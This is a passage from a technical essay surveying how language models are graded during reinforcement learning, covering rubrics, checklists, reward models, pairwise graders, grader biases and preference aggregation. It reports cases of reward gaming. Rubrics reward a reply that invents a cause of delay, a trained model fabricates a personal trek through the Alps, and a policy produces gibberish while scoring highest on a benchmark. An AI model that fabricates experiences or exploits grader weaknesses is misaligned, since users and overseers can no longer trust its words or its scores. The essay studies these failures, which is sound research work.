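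A smaller experiment separated the effect of the rubric from that of the reference answer. The researchers trained on 3,500 HealthBench prompts, for which physicians had already written rubrics, and tested on 1,000 others. All three rubric methods in this comparison used implicit aggregation.

| Training method | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers, without reinforcement learning | 20.4% |
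| Plain score from 1 to 10 | 23.9% |
| Score from 1 to 10 with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Physician-written rubric | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubric, based on a reference answer | 35.9% |

The best method beat the plain score by 12 percentage points. Showing the grader a reference answer accounted for 7.8 of those points, and turning the answer into a rubric added the other 4.2. The weakest rubric method, in which a model wrote its own criteria without an expert answer, scored 32.0%, against 31.7% for grading with a reference answer. That difference does not support the paper's claim that the rubric method was significantly better. The model's criteria seem to have helped about as much as an expert answer did, which would be useful where reference answers are scarce.

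GPT-4o-mini graded the responses in both training and evaluation, so some of the improvement may come from learning what that model scores highly rather than from giving better medical advice. HealthBench also scores responses against rubrics, which may favour a policy trained on rubrics. Both problems affect the GPQA-Diamond result less because its questions have fixed answers, but the gain there was much smaller.

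Rubrics also made the choice of grader less important. Gunjal and colleagues repeated the medical training with four graders. With the smallest, Qwen-7B-Instruct, the rubric raised the policy's score from 22.0% to 26.7%. With a 14-billion-parameter version of the same model, the difference was only 0.1 points, but the benefit did not shrink steadily as graders got larger. The paper covers medicine and science questions and leaves tool use and other agent tasks for later work.

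### Who writes the criteria

Physicians' rubrics and model-written rubrics led to similar scores in that experiment. This doesn't show that experts are unnecessary, because the model had worked from reference answers, which Gunjal and colleagues treat as a stand-in for expert supervision. Without reference answers, the score ranged from 31.1% to 34.2%, depending on which model wrote the rubric.

*RUBAS* (2026), a study of training agents to act safely, compared rubrics drafted by three models with human-revised versions for 200 training tasks. The scoring patterns were broadly similar, but the revised rubrics were generally stricter, which suggests that the revisers mostly tightened permissive or vague criteria. For the late order, a draft might include "Explains the delay", which attempt A satisfies. A reviser would change it to "Gives the true cause of the delay".

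Surge AI, which supplies human-written training data, argues for having experts write the rubric from the start. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (Mehta, Panavas and colleagues, 2026) describes the company's collection of 1,000 training prompts, mostly for business writing, scheduling and similar office work. Each prompt has a rubric of 10 to 40 criteria. One expert wrote the prompt and a reference response, an expert wrote the rubric against that response, and a second expert reviewed the result.

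Mehta and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on about 900 of these prompts, with GPT-5-mini as the grader. On held-out prompts, the average share of criteria satisfied rose from 57.9% to 73.4%, close to the 73.9% scored by a model about 60 times as large without this training. The trained model also improved on two outside tests of instruction following, from 28.2% to 36.6% on one and from 41.1% to 51.2% on the other. These figures come from a single training run.

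The same paper reports results for agents in CoreCraft, a simulated company where they handle customer support through software tools. Experts wrote the rubrics for the tasks. After one pass through the training tasks, the open-weight model GLM 4.6 solved 36.8% of new CoreCraft tasks, up from 25.4%. Its score on the retail part of τ²-Bench, the successor to τ-bench, rose from 68.7% to 76.1%. That benchmark has its own grading procedure, so it is harder to attribute this gain to habits learned from the training grader.

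These results show that expert rubrics can train a model well, but not that the experts were necessary, because the researchers did not train on the same prompts with model-written rubrics. They cite other work in which the same grader was about 27 points more accurate with human-written rubrics than with model-written ones, but that result is about grading, not the trained policy.

Another approach takes the criteria from the user's instruction. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) describes a method that turns an instruction into yes-or-no questions. For a request to translate a sentence into Spanish, the questions are whether the text is in Spanish and whether it is an accurate and complete translation. The researchers tried two ways of writing the questions. In the first, a model read the instruction and listed its requirements. In the second,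 a model looked at several responses of varying quality, listed the ways they might fail, and gave each item a weight from 0 to 100. Training with the second kind of checklist generally produced better models, perhaps because a list drawn from the instruction alone tends to repeat it.

The researchers applied the second method to 130,000 real user instructions. A large model, Qwen2.5-72B, scored each response on each item from 0 to 100, and the researchers averaged 25 such scores to reduce random error. Where a program could check the item exactly, such as whether a word appears, they averaged the program's result into the score. They kept only the 40% of response pairs that differed most on at least one item, then used direct preference optimization to train a smaller model to prefer the response with the higher weighted score in each pair. Unlike GRPO, this method learns from a fixed set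 of comparisons and generates no new attempts during training.

The comparison with a grader that had no checklist is especially informative, because the same 72-billion-parameter model did the grading in both cases.

| Training signal | InFoBench (detailed instructions) | FollowBench (all constraints met) | Arena-Hard (general requests) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 78.1 | 71.4 | 51.3 |
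| Grader without a checklist | 76.1 | 70.3 | 51.0 |
| Skywork, a leading reward model | 82.0 | 69.5 | 55.1 |
| Grader with a checklist | 84.1 | 75.3 | 54.6 |

Checklists were the only signal that improved the model on all five benchmarks in the study. But the title's claim is too broad, because Skywork scored slightly higher on Arena-Hard and much higher on AlpacaEval (44.8 against 36.2). Checklists seem to help most when a request contains many explicit requirements, which is also when they are easiest to write.

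Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*, built a bank of more than 10,000 rubrics for a system called Rubicon. People wrote some, models wrote others, and the rest were written jointly. Some apply to a single prompt and others to a type of task. Training on just over 5,000 examples raised a Qwen model's average on seven tests of writing, emotional intelligence and instruction following from 65.3 to 70.5. The team reports that adding rubrics indiscriminately brought only marginal gains, so they tested each set before using it.

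Huang and colleagues found a conflict between rubrics. Training only on creativity and empathy lowered the score on IFEval, a test of exact formatting instructions, by 5.9 points. Training only on instruction following lowered the score on a test of emotional intelligence by 2.2 points. They reduced the conflict by training first on strict instructions and then on open-ended tasks, though the final model still lost 1.85 points on IFEval.

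The resources this approach needs vary widely. In *Autorubric* (2026), grading 50 training steps on a set of 402 prompts cost about $12, using criteria that experts had already written. Grading for the checklist study took about four days on eight high-end processors. Expert writing is harder to speed up. In *OpenRubrics*, Liu, Xu and colleagues instead collected a large set of prompts and model-generated rubrics to train other models to write rubrics.

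### What makes a criterion gradable

Common advice is to make each criterion test one thing, but Mehta and colleagues warn against taking this too literally and recommend the smallest unit that is still meaningful. For example, suppose the manager in the late-order case splits "Gives the true cause of the delay" into "Gives a cause" and "The cause is true", worth 1.5 points each. Attempt A now earns 1.5 points for its invented cause, and its reward rises from 0.7 to 0.85. A reply that acknowledged the delay and offered a remedy but gave no cause would score only 0.7, so training would favour inventing a cause over giving none.

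They also advise writers to work out what the user wants before writing any criteria. In their example, a user reads an economics article in Spanish, summarises it fluently, and asks for help improving their Spanish. A rubric based only on the words of the request would reward a list of beginner's vocabulary.

The writer then tests each criterion with the model grader. The writer grades a reference response by hand and checks that the grader agrees, then edits the response so that the correct verdict changes and checks that the grader's verdict changes too. One criterion required a poem to avoid alliteration, and the grader failed a poem for the phrase "his heart". The writer fixed this by defining the kind of alliteration that counted.

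For factual criteria, Mehta and colleagues put the answer in the criterion so that the grader does not have to recall it. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) develop the same idea in *QUBRIC*. They call a criterion constitutive if the grader can apply it using only the criterion and the response. An example is "the response explains that water expands when freezing due to hydrogen bonding". A presupposing criterion would be "the explanation is scientifically accurate", which the grader can't apply without knowing the science. "Gives the true cause of the delay" is also presupposing. If the records show that the courier sent the parcel to the wrong depot, the manager can write that into the criterion.

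Zhang and colleagues measured how well each of four graders agreed with a fifth, using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Kappa averaged 0.72 for constitutive criteria and 0.61 for presupposing ones. It was lower on presupposing criteria for all four graders, but only 59 of the 5,386 criteria were presupposing, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

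A rubric criterion can leave a lot open. Rubicon's rubric for a plain narrative style rewards short, plain sentences and a response's capacity to "feel right". Huang and colleagues present one of the trained model's answers as a success. Asked when it had felt most alive, the model described a solo trek through the Swiss Alps that never happened, and wrote "My body was a symphony of ache". Before this training, the model had answered that it was an AI without such experiences. A reader who takes the question as an invitation to write fiction may not object to the trek, but the prose is hardly plain, and the rubric had no criterion about inventing a past.

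Zhang and colleagues, most of whom work at Amazon, argue that a vague question cannot have a precise rubric because too many different answers would be good. Their example is a user's question about what testosterone level is safe in men. A model that simply narrowed the question rewrote it to ask for the upper limit in a particular 2018 guideline. Every sampled response failed all six criteria in the resulting rubric, so the rubric could not distinguish better answers from worse ones.

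QUBRIC collects the main points that several strong models make in answer to the original question, then builds a scenario around one or two of those points. In the new version, a sports medicine consultant has to reason about a hormone reading of 1,450 ng/dL in an Olympic powerlifter. A model writes the criteria by comparing a stronger model's response with the policy's and identifying what the policy's response left out. The criteria here include ruling out natural causes and considering outside sources of the hormone, and 10 of the 13 separated some sampled responses from others. A filter then removes prompts that are too easy or too hard for the policy.

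Zhang and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on 8,000 such prompts and compared it with versions that lacked parts of the method.

| Prompts used for rubric training | Arena-Hard, hard prompts |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 71.0 |
| Original prompts | 68.6 |
| Prompts reworded but not narrowed | 67.1 |
| Scenarios written without the main points | 73.6 |
| Full method | 76.5 |

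Training with rubrics on the original prompts made the model worse on this test, which suggests that using a rubric isn't always better than using none. The full method also raised the average score on three tests of legal, moral and narrative reasoning by 6.3 points, though each of those results comes from one run. It lowered the IFEval score from 84.0 to 82.3.

One objection to QUBRIC is that it makes a question gradable by replacing it with a different one. The man who asked about safe levels was not a consultant with a laboratory result, and a good answer to him might begin by asking why he wants to know. Designers of database checks do something similar when they give a simulated customer a fixed preference. The model also improved on Arena-Hard, whose prompts Zhang and colleagues did not rewrite, which suggests that what it learned carries over to ordinary requests, but no rubric measured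 how it handles vague ones.

### Combining the verdicts

Even with sound criteria, a weighted sum can rank attempts badly because a strength on one criterion can offset a failure on another. Under the manager's original weights, a reply that acknowledges the delay and gives the true cause but omits the remedy scores 0.5, while Attempt A, which invents a cause, scores 0.7. If a group contained only these two, training would favour A.

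The bicarbonate rubric has the same weakness. Gunjal and colleagues told the model writing the rubrics that a response missing an essential criterion is invalid. But their scoring just adds up points, with weights of 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for common mistakes to avoid. A response that recommended the full 780 milliequivalents at once could still earn 1.7 of the 5.3 available points, a reward of 0.32, for applying the bicarbonate formula and using the patient's data.

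Rubicon includes a veto, so failing a critical criterion cancels the credit for all the others. It also reduces the extra reward for improving on any one criterion beyond a certain level, which increases the incentive to improve on the others.

Mehta and colleagues propose a formula with three kinds of criteria:

reward = share of required criteria met + α × share of bonus criteria met − β × share of penalty criteria violated

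The developer chooses α and β. Meeting a bonus criterion adds to the reward, missing a penalty criterion subtracts from it, and neither has any effect otherwise. If "Makes no false statement" is a penalty criterion with β = 1, and the remedy and the acknowledgement are required, A scores 1 − 1 = 0. The honest reply without a remedy scores 0.5 and now ranks higher. Mehta and colleagues did not test bonus or penalty criteria on their instruction-following data, where they treated every criterion as required.

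There is little evidence so far that fine adjustments to the weights matter. When Gunjal and colleagues removed the importance labels from their rubrics, the HealthBench score rose from 37.2% to 38.8%. Using only the essential criteria lowered it to 34.9%. Apparently the same recipe scored 35.9% in their comparison of model-written and physicians' rubrics, so a difference of a point or two may be chance. The range of criteria appears to have mattered more than their weights.

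Their better results with implicit aggregation also cast doubt on adding up separate verdicts at all. Chen and colleagues cite a study in which, on tasks where completeness matters, graders that read a detailed rubric and gave one overall judgement did better than graders that checked each criterion separately. Separate checks made it harder to notice what the answer as a whole had left out.

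## The case for holistic model graders

Most people can tell a kind reply from a curt one, but few could define kindness well enough for someone else to apply the definition. Supporters of holistic graders argue that if people recognise good work more reliably than they can describe it, any written list of criteria will leave out part of what they value. They conclude that a grader should learn people's judgement from examples, or apply its own to the whole piece of work. For the late order, such a grader could rank attempt B above the curt attempt C without a definition of courtesy.

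Literature reviews provide some evidence for this view. In *LitReview Arena*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue that many of the qualities that make a review useful are "inherently intuition-based". The way a review divides up a field, for example, is an argument about how the field's parts relate. The study collected about 3,000 judgements from 105 researchers, who compared pairs of anonymous drafts on topics they knew. They chose which draft was more useful overall and which was better on each of four qualities, or answered that the drafts were equally good or both bad.

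| Question | How often two experts agreed |
|---|---|
| Overall usefulness | 86.1% |
| Coverage of the literature | 83.3% |
| Structure | 63.9% |
| Support for claims | 55.6% |
| Research suggestions | 55.6% |

The experts often agreed on the overall verdict but disagreed about the qualities behind it. A rubric that scored support for claims and research suggestions separately would have added up the judgements on which they differed most.

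Experts can also show what they value by correcting a draft. *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (2025) describes reward models trained on 1,282 pairs, each with an AI-written paragraph and an expert's edited version. The training treats the edited version as better, so the expert doesn't have to explain what was wrong with the original.

### Reward models trained on comparisons

Developers build holistic graders in four main ways, which differ in what the grader reads and how much work it does.

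| Design | Input | Output | Work for a group of 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | The task and one attempt | One number | 16 quick calculations, with no text to write |
| Prompted score | The task and one attempt | A score from 1 to 10 | 16 calls to a language model |
| Generative reward model | The task and one or more attempts | Written reasoning, then scores | Up to 16 critiques, multiplied by the number of votes |
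| Pairwise grader | The task and two attempts | A preference, often with reasoning | 15 comparisons with a shared reference, or 30 in both orders |

Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry formula given earlier, which Bradley and Terry published in 1952 to rank things from paired comparisons. Suppose an untrained reward model scores attempt B at 1.2 and attempt C at 0.4. The difference is 0.8, so the formula gives a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−0.8)), or 69%, that the service manager prefers B.

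Training penalises the model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to her actual choice. If she chooses B, the penalty is −ln 0.69, or 0.37, and training slightly widens the gap between the scores. If she chooses C, the penalty is −ln 0.31, or 1.17, and training pushes the gap in the opposite direction more than twice as strongly. A score of 1.2 means nothing by itself, because the probabilities depend only on the differences between scores and would stay the same if 5 were added to every score.

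A trained reward model takes little compute to run, but the comparisons used to train it can be expensive to collect. Fein, Russo and colleagues (2026) assembled 43,827 pairs of stories from Reddit to train graders of creative writing. Reward models are also hard to inspect. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, in a 2024 comment that Simon Willison quoted on his blog, called the reward model "just a vibe check" that gives high scores to whatever human raters tend to like. Supporters of holistic grading could accept much of that description, since the method is meant to capture what people like without defining it.

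### Asking a model for a score

A developer without comparisons can ask a capable language model to rate each attempt from 1 to 10. This requires no training, but the scale is coarse, so attempts of different quality can tie and give GRPO nothing to learn from. Gunjal and colleagues showed in medical experiments that a rubric can make such scores more useful.

*Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested one small grader, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, with and without a rubric written by another model. Across ten tests, the rubric raised the grader's average accuracy in picking the better answer from 64.9% to 71.3%. The largest gain was on requests with precise constraints, from 13.2% to 42.5%. On one test of ordinary chat, the rubric lowered accuracy from 89.6% to 79.6%. A rubric seems to help when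 the request itself lists requirements, but it can make grading less accurate on other requests.

### Graders that reason before scoring

A generative reward model writes out its reasoning before giving a score. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces one called DeepSeek-GRM. It reads a task and one or more answers, writes principles for judging them, criticises each answer against those principles, and scores each from 1 to 10. For the late order, it might write a principle that puts honesty about the delay first, then compare the attempts on that basis. The grader does use criteria, but it generates them for each case, and no person has to write or approve them.

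Liu and colleagues trained the grader in two stages. They first sampled several judgements of each task and kept only those whose scores agreed with the recorded preference, leaving out tasks where every judgement was right. They then applied GRPO to the grader. The reward was +1 if a judgement gave the preferred answer the highest score and −1 otherwise. A program can compute this reward, even though no program can determine which answer is better, because it only compares the grader's choice with the recorded one.

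The grader can also judge the same answers many times, using different principles each time, and add up the scores. With 32 judgements, the possible totals run from 32 to 320, which makes ties much rarer. A second model can discard the judgements that look least reliable. The table gives average scores across four collections of tests for graders built on the same 27-billion-parameter model.

| Grader | Average score |
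|---|---|
| Prompted model | 67.8 |
| Bradley–Terry reward model | 68.6 |
| DeepSeek-GRM, one judgement | 69.9 |
| DeepSeek-GRM, 32 judgements | 71.0 |
| DeepSeek-GRM, best 16 of 32 judgements | 72.8 |

The gains are real but small for 32 times the work. The Bradley–Terry model was also better at identifying correct answers on questions that have them, scoring 66.7 against 59.8 for a single DeepSeek-GRM judgement, though it did worse on other tests. Writing the principles did help, as DeepSeek-GRM's single-judgement average fell to 67.5 without that step.

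Averaging repeated judgements reduces random error. In the earlier example of a grader whose scores have a random error of 0.05, two attempts with a true gap of 0.01 are ranked in the wrong order 44% of the time. If the errors are independent, averaging 32 scores for each attempt lowers this to about 21%. Averaging cannot remove a consistent bias, such as one towards long answers.

Later graders of this type, including RM-R1 and RRM, were trained with reinforcement learning to reason at greater length. In a comparison by Xu and colleagues, the best 32-billion-parameter version of RM-R1 averaged 74.0%, while a 7-billion-parameter version averaged 61.7%. Xu and colleagues also trained one model to write a rubric and another to choose between answers using it, rewarding both when the choice matched the recorded preference. Their system averaged 74.8% with 8-billion-parameter models. It uses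 written criteria, but learns which criteria to write from people's overall choices.

### Comparing attempts with one another

It's often easier to say which of two stories is better than to give either a mark out of ten. In *Writing-Zero*, Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025) used this in a four-step method for training a creative writing model at Alibaba.

1. The policy writes a group of responses to one prompt, for example 16.
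2. A program picks one of them at random as a temporary reference.
3. A grader compares each of the others with the reference. It writes principles and a critique, then gives both responses a score from 0 to 10.
4. A response that beats the reference receives an advantage of +1, and one that does not receives −1.

This replaces GRPO's calculation of a mean and a standard deviation. The size of a win doesn't affect the advantage, so a response slightly better than the reference gets the same advantage as one far better. An unusually strong or weak reference would give nearly every response the same result, so the method skips any prompt where the split between wins and losses is 13 to 3 or more uneven. Jia and colleagues considered keeping the best response from an earlier round as the reference, but the policy improved so quickly that an old response soon became too easy to beat.

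They compared this method with GRPO using a Bradley–Terry reward model. On 211 writing requests, a separate reward model scored the pairwise-trained policy 3.84 and the Bradley–Terry policy 2.83. The human evidence is weaker. In a second pair of models, which had first been trained on example answers, people preferred the pairwise-trained model's response on 28 of 166 prompts and the other model's on 18, and rated the remaining 120 equal. If the two models were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur about 18% of the time.

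The pairwise grader, which Jia and colleagues had trained on much less data, was less accurate than the reward model at predicting recorded preferences (57.5% against 64.7% on creative writing). The two training runs also used different algorithms, so the better result may be due as much to how the method turned judgements into advantages as to the judgements themselves.

### Grading against a reference answer

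Any of these graders can also use a reference answer written by an expert or a stronger model. Jia and colleagues place this approach between mathematics, where a rule can check the answer, and creative writing, where no definitive answer exists. It suits questions that have a right answer but many ways to phrase it.

A reference answer helps most when it supplies a fact that every good answer must contain. A grader that cannot supply the safe first dose of sodium bicarbonate can still check whether a response gives the same dose as the expert's answer. This is consistent with the large gain from reference answers in Gunjal and colleagues' medical experiments.

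A model grader is a poor substitute for running code. *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin et al., 2026) describes how a team at Meta generated practice conversations for coding models. The team had a weak and a strong model attempt each task, then ran tests on their solutions to choose conversations of suitable difficulty. When a model grader compared the solutions with the correct answer instead, the model trained on the resulting conversations averaged 25.0 on three coding benchmarks, compared with 34.0 when the team used tests.

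Grading against a reference can also penalize good work for being different. If the reference for the late order is an honest message with an immediate refund, a grader that rewards resemblance will mark attempt B down for offering the customer a choice. The film-recommendation study described earlier had this problem, because the score depended heavily on whose reply served as the reference. A developer can ask whether two excellent answers to the same task would have to agree, as two correct doses would, or could differ in almost every sentence, as two condolence letters might.

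Expert work can show the grader what a good standard looks like instead of serving as the answer to match. Zhao and colleagues gave their grader earlier comparisons on similar topics, along with research gaps that experts had identified in their own drafts. They then ranked the human drafts and nine AI systems by the grader's choices and compared that ranking with the experts' ranking. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, rose from 0.467 to 0.792 for overall usefulness and from 0.430 to 0.842 for research suggestions. With only ten entries, a few changes in rank can shift these figures considerably. But the examples worked better than the same number chosen at random, which suggests that their content mattered.

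### Length, position and style

Researchers have measured several ways in which features other than quality affect a grader's verdict.

When Li and colleagues asked models to write a missing section of a research paper with no word limit, the sections were often two or three times as long as the originals, and the extra length tended to raise their scores. The team then set a target length and used a program to lower the score of any section that missed it by too much. Jia and colleagues found that their Bradley–Terry reward model also gave higher scores to answers that ended by explaining how well they had met the request. The policy trained on it wrote explanations about seven times as long as those from the policy trained with the pairwise grader.

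Model graders can favour a response because of its position. Jia and colleagues showed Claude 3.5 Sonnet pairs of responses in both orders, and it chose the first response about 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from a grader without position bias. Its choice must therefore have followed the order, rather than the content, in at least a fifth of the pairs. Their own grader initially favoured the second response. The usual remedy is to run each comparison in both orders and count only consistent wins, or give half credit when the verdicts conflict. This doubles the number of grader calls.

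**The style of AI writing.** In Zhao and colleagues' study, experts ranked human drafts first among the ten sources, while a model grader, Qwen3-235B, ranked them eighth. The grader placed its own model's drafts fifth, where the experts had placed them seventh, but it also favoured AI writing in general. On overall usefulness, it chose the same draft as another model, DeepSeek-V3.2, 74.7% of the time, and agreed with the experts only 60.6% of the time. A second model's agreement is therefore weak confirmation, since both models can share the same bias. An informal test in *On Slop*, a LessWrong forum post, gave a more extreme result. Its author, ranking the texts blind, preferred human writing to a model's rewriting in 90% of cases, while the model grader preferred it in 5%.

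The grader in Zhao and colleagues' study did much better when the human drafts were left out. Its ranking of the nine AI systems then nearly matched the experts', with a rank correlation of 0.97. This matters for training because GRPO also compares only AI-written attempts, all from one policy. GRPO subtracts the group's mean, which removes any bonus that every attempt receives equally. But some attempts will have more of the favoured style than others, and that difference remains in the advantages. A ranking of systems also averages over many comparisons, while GRPO acts on the scores for each task.

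**Text with little or no usable content.** One of Jia and colleagues' policies began to produce gibberish while training on Bradley–Terry scores. It still got the highest score in their comparison, 8.87, on WritingBench, a public test with automatic grading. The separate reward model they used for evaluation gave it a low score, so at least some graders can detect the problem.

### Meta's test on research papers

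Meta ran the most detailed recent study of the preference for AI writing, publishing its first results on a research blog in September 2026 and a full account in *Aligning Autoresearch* the following month. The researchers removed the abstract, introduction, related-work section or conclusion from a published computer-science paper, and a model read the rest and wrote a replacement of about the same length. A model grader then read the paper with both versions of the section and chose the better one. The researchers told the grader not to assume that either version was the original, and had it judge every pair in both orders.

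GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 each served as writer and as grader. Depending on the combination, the grader preferred the AI-written section in 63.5% to 84.6% of comparisons. These percentages match 33 and 44 out of 52, and the researchers developed their remedy on a collection of 52 sections. If that collection was the sample, the exact figures are uncertain because it is small, though the grader preferred the AI-written section more often than not in every combination.

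The researchers also had GPT-5.6 design instructions for writing a rubric for each section. The AI-written version scored higher every time under those rubrics. The criteria listed claims, methods and results that the section should mention, so they rewarded a summary of the whole paper and penalised authors for deliberately leaving out details. The rubrics made an existing bias worse, which supports the complaint that a list can miss what makes writing good.

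The researchers assumed that the original sections were better than the AI-written ones, but no panel of readers compared them. They had Muse Spark 1.1, a Meta model, rate the writing in 400 papers and took the 13 with the highest ratings. Zhao and colleagues' experts preferred human drafts to AI drafts in 77% of the comparisons that had a winner, which is some evidence for the assumption. But the experts were judging whole literature reviews, and most of the AI systems were older.

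Meta addressed this by learning the rubric from examples of good writing, so the experts did not have to write down their criteria. The researchers paired each expert section with a model's version and used a language model, Kimi K2.6, to revise the general instructions for writing rubrics. After each revision, they measured the average gap between the expert's score and the model's. On sections that Kimi had not seen, the gap went from −4.2 to +2.76 after five rounds. The revised instructions treat keeping to the section's purpose as the most important quality and tell the grader that "Omission Is a Virtue".

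Li and colleagues then trained Qwen3.5-27B with rubrics of this kind and had GPT-5.6 grade the results on a scale where the human originals receive 10.

| Task | Before training | After training | Best other model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper sections (lowest score on three sets of rubrics) | 8.1 | 9.6 | 9.4 |
| Continuing a story | 2.8 | 8.2 | 6.8 |
| Wikipedia sections | 2.7 | 4.0 | 8.9 |

On one of the three sets of rubrics for paper sections, eight of the ten models scored above the human originals. The researchers had designed that set to expose the faults of a policy they had already trained once. It exposed them, giving that policy a 7.0, but did poorly at separating other models from experts. This suggests that a learned rubric may need revising whenever the writer changes.

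The human test was small, with only 38 blind comparisons. The researchers preferred the trained model to the untrained one in 16 of 18 comparisons on sections of their own papers and 19 of 20 on stories. Novaknown's *A Potential Solution to AI Slop* (2026) points out that these judgements were the human evidence behind a claim by Jason Weston, one of the researchers, that the team had "solved the AI slop problem". They are good evidence that training improved this model, but they do not show that it writes as well as the experts, because the test did not include the experts' sections.

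### How closely graders match people

How often a grader picks the answer that people preferred depends heavily on the kind of work. On most of these tests, guessing would score 50%.

| Work | Grader | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Ten tests of chat and instruction following (average) | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 78.5% |
| The same ten tests | RM-R1, 32 billion parameters | 74.0% |
| Stories from Reddit | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 73% |
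| Creative writing in Chinese | Alibaba's Bradley–Terry model | 64.7% |
| Literature reviews | Qwen3-235B | 60.6% |

A high score on one test may not predict a high score on another. INF-ORM, a large reward model, chose correctly 95.1% of the time on RewardBench, a widely used general test, but only 56.6% of the time on the Chinese creative writing. Training on the kind of work being graded can help. Fein and colleagues report that reward models trained on stories like the Reddit ones graded them better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best ready-made grader.

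Supporters of holistic graders reply that the graders tested are old, and that each new generation of language models brings better ones at no extra effort. The figures above do show an advantage for stronger models. Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 13.6 points more than the smaller Flash-Lite when both judged without a rubric. A rubric also cannot make up for a grader that cannot detect the difference it describes. In Meta's study, the weakest of four graders preferred AI-written stories and Wikipedia sections to the human originals even with the learned rubrics, while the three stronger graders favoured the originals.

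But GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 are much newer than any grader in the table, and they still preferred the AI-written paper sections when Meta gave them no further guidance. More reasoning doesn't reliably fix the problem either. Liu and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, graded a sample of RewardBench less well than a smaller model with some training in grading. More capable models seem to be better at applying a standard, but someone may still need to show them which standard to apply.

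Expert examples can do that, as the experiments by Meta and by Zhao and colleagues suggest, but the examples also tie the grader to the taste of whoever produced them. Zhao and colleagues warn that a grader calibrated to experts' current preferences may favour familiar forms and fashionable topics, and discourage valuable unconventional work.

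## The case for standards that depend on the person and the situation

A grader that has learned from experts' examples still gives each output one score, whoever asked for it. Some researchers think this is a mistake, because competent people can want different things for good reasons and a request can leave something unspecified. In those cases, they argue, the reward should depend on who is asking and why.

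Suppose that 55% of a shop's customers with late orders want a refund and 45% want store credit. An attempt is worth 1 if the customer gets the remedy she wants and 0 otherwise. The shop fits a reward model to pooled comparisons from many customers. Because 55% choose the refund, the Bradley–Terry formula scores it about 0.2 higher than store credit. GRPO turns that small gap into a strong signal, so the policy learns to always give a refund, the remedy that 55% of customers want.

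Suppose 55% of customers want a refund and the rest want credit. An agent that assigns remedies at random in those proportions gives the right one only 50.5% of the time, which is worse than always refunding. The agent can instead ask the customer which she wants. If the right remedy is worth 1 and the time and annoyance of the question subtract 0.1, asking first yields 0.9.

The agent should ask only when the penalty for asking is smaller than the risk of guessing wrong. If the penalty is 0.1, it should stop asking once it is more than 90% sure of the answer, for instance because the customer has already requested a refund.

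### Disagreement as information

Developers usually train on the majority's choice and treat dissent as noise. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested that assumption on two collections of comparisons, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, in which several annotators judged each pair of responses. Annotators disagreed about which response was better on 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs, not counting pairs where nobody had more than a slight preference. The researchers read samples of these pairs and recorded the causes of disagreement, sometimes more than one per pair.

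| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| The request had several valid readings | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, as in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

Most of these causes are not mistakes by the annotators. A beginner and a specialist can prefer different explanations of quantum mechanics and both be right about which serves them better. Identifying the causes also took judgement, and the researchers agreed only moderately, but errors explain a minority of cases in both collections.

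Model graders rarely reflect such disagreement. On MultiPref, a model grader named a winner in 73.8% of contested pairs and 73.1% of pairs on which the annotators agreed. Graders can also penalise an agent for asking for clarification. On ambiguous requests, a model grader scored responses that covered several readings 8.48 out of 10 on average, and responses that asked for clarification 6.94. Such a grader might mark attempt B down for asking the question that makes it valuable.

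### What pooled comparisons add up to

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out what a standard reward model learns from people who want different things. They use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects people's feedback but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the customer's preferred remedy. They proved that, with hidden context, standard preference learning ranks outputs by Borda count, a rule from voting theory that scores each output by the average probability that a person prefers it to another output.

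Three possible replies to the late order show how this can go wrong. The table leaves out the comparison of each reply with itself, which is part of the paper's definition but does not affect the ranking.

| Reply | Value to the 55% who want a refund | Value to the 45% who want credit | Average value | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund at once | 1 | 0 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Ask first | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
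| Credit at once | 0 | 1 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

The immediate refund beats each of the other replies in 55% of comparisons, so its Borda count is 0.55. Asking beats the credit 55% of the time but the refund only 45%, which averages 0.50. The reward model therefore ranks the immediate refund first, although asking is worth far more on average. A comparison records which reply a customer prefers but not by how much. Customers who want a refund lose only 0.1 if the agent asks, while customers who want credit lose 0.9 if it refunds immediately instead of asking, but both groups' comparisons count equally.

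The ranking also depends on which other replies are in the collection. Suppose the shop adds a clumsier version of the credit reply, which everyone likes slightly less than the original. The original wins all its comparisons with the clumsier version, so its Borda count rises to 0.63 and overtakes the refund's, although 55% of customers still prefer the refund.

Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that this gives people a reason to misreport what they want. In the three-reply case, customers who want credit could claim that being asked is their first choice. The Borda count of asking would rise to about 0.73, and the trained agent would ask them instead of refunding them.

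The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons, random pairing and a reward model that can fit any set of scores. The researchers also show that the ranking matches average value if hidden context acts like the same random noise on every output. The two can differ when hidden context affects some outputs much more than others. In their example, a college-admissions chatbot learns from customers, most of whom have high incomes and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which are aid for poorer students. It learns to leave the grants out, which helps most users slightly and harms a few badly.

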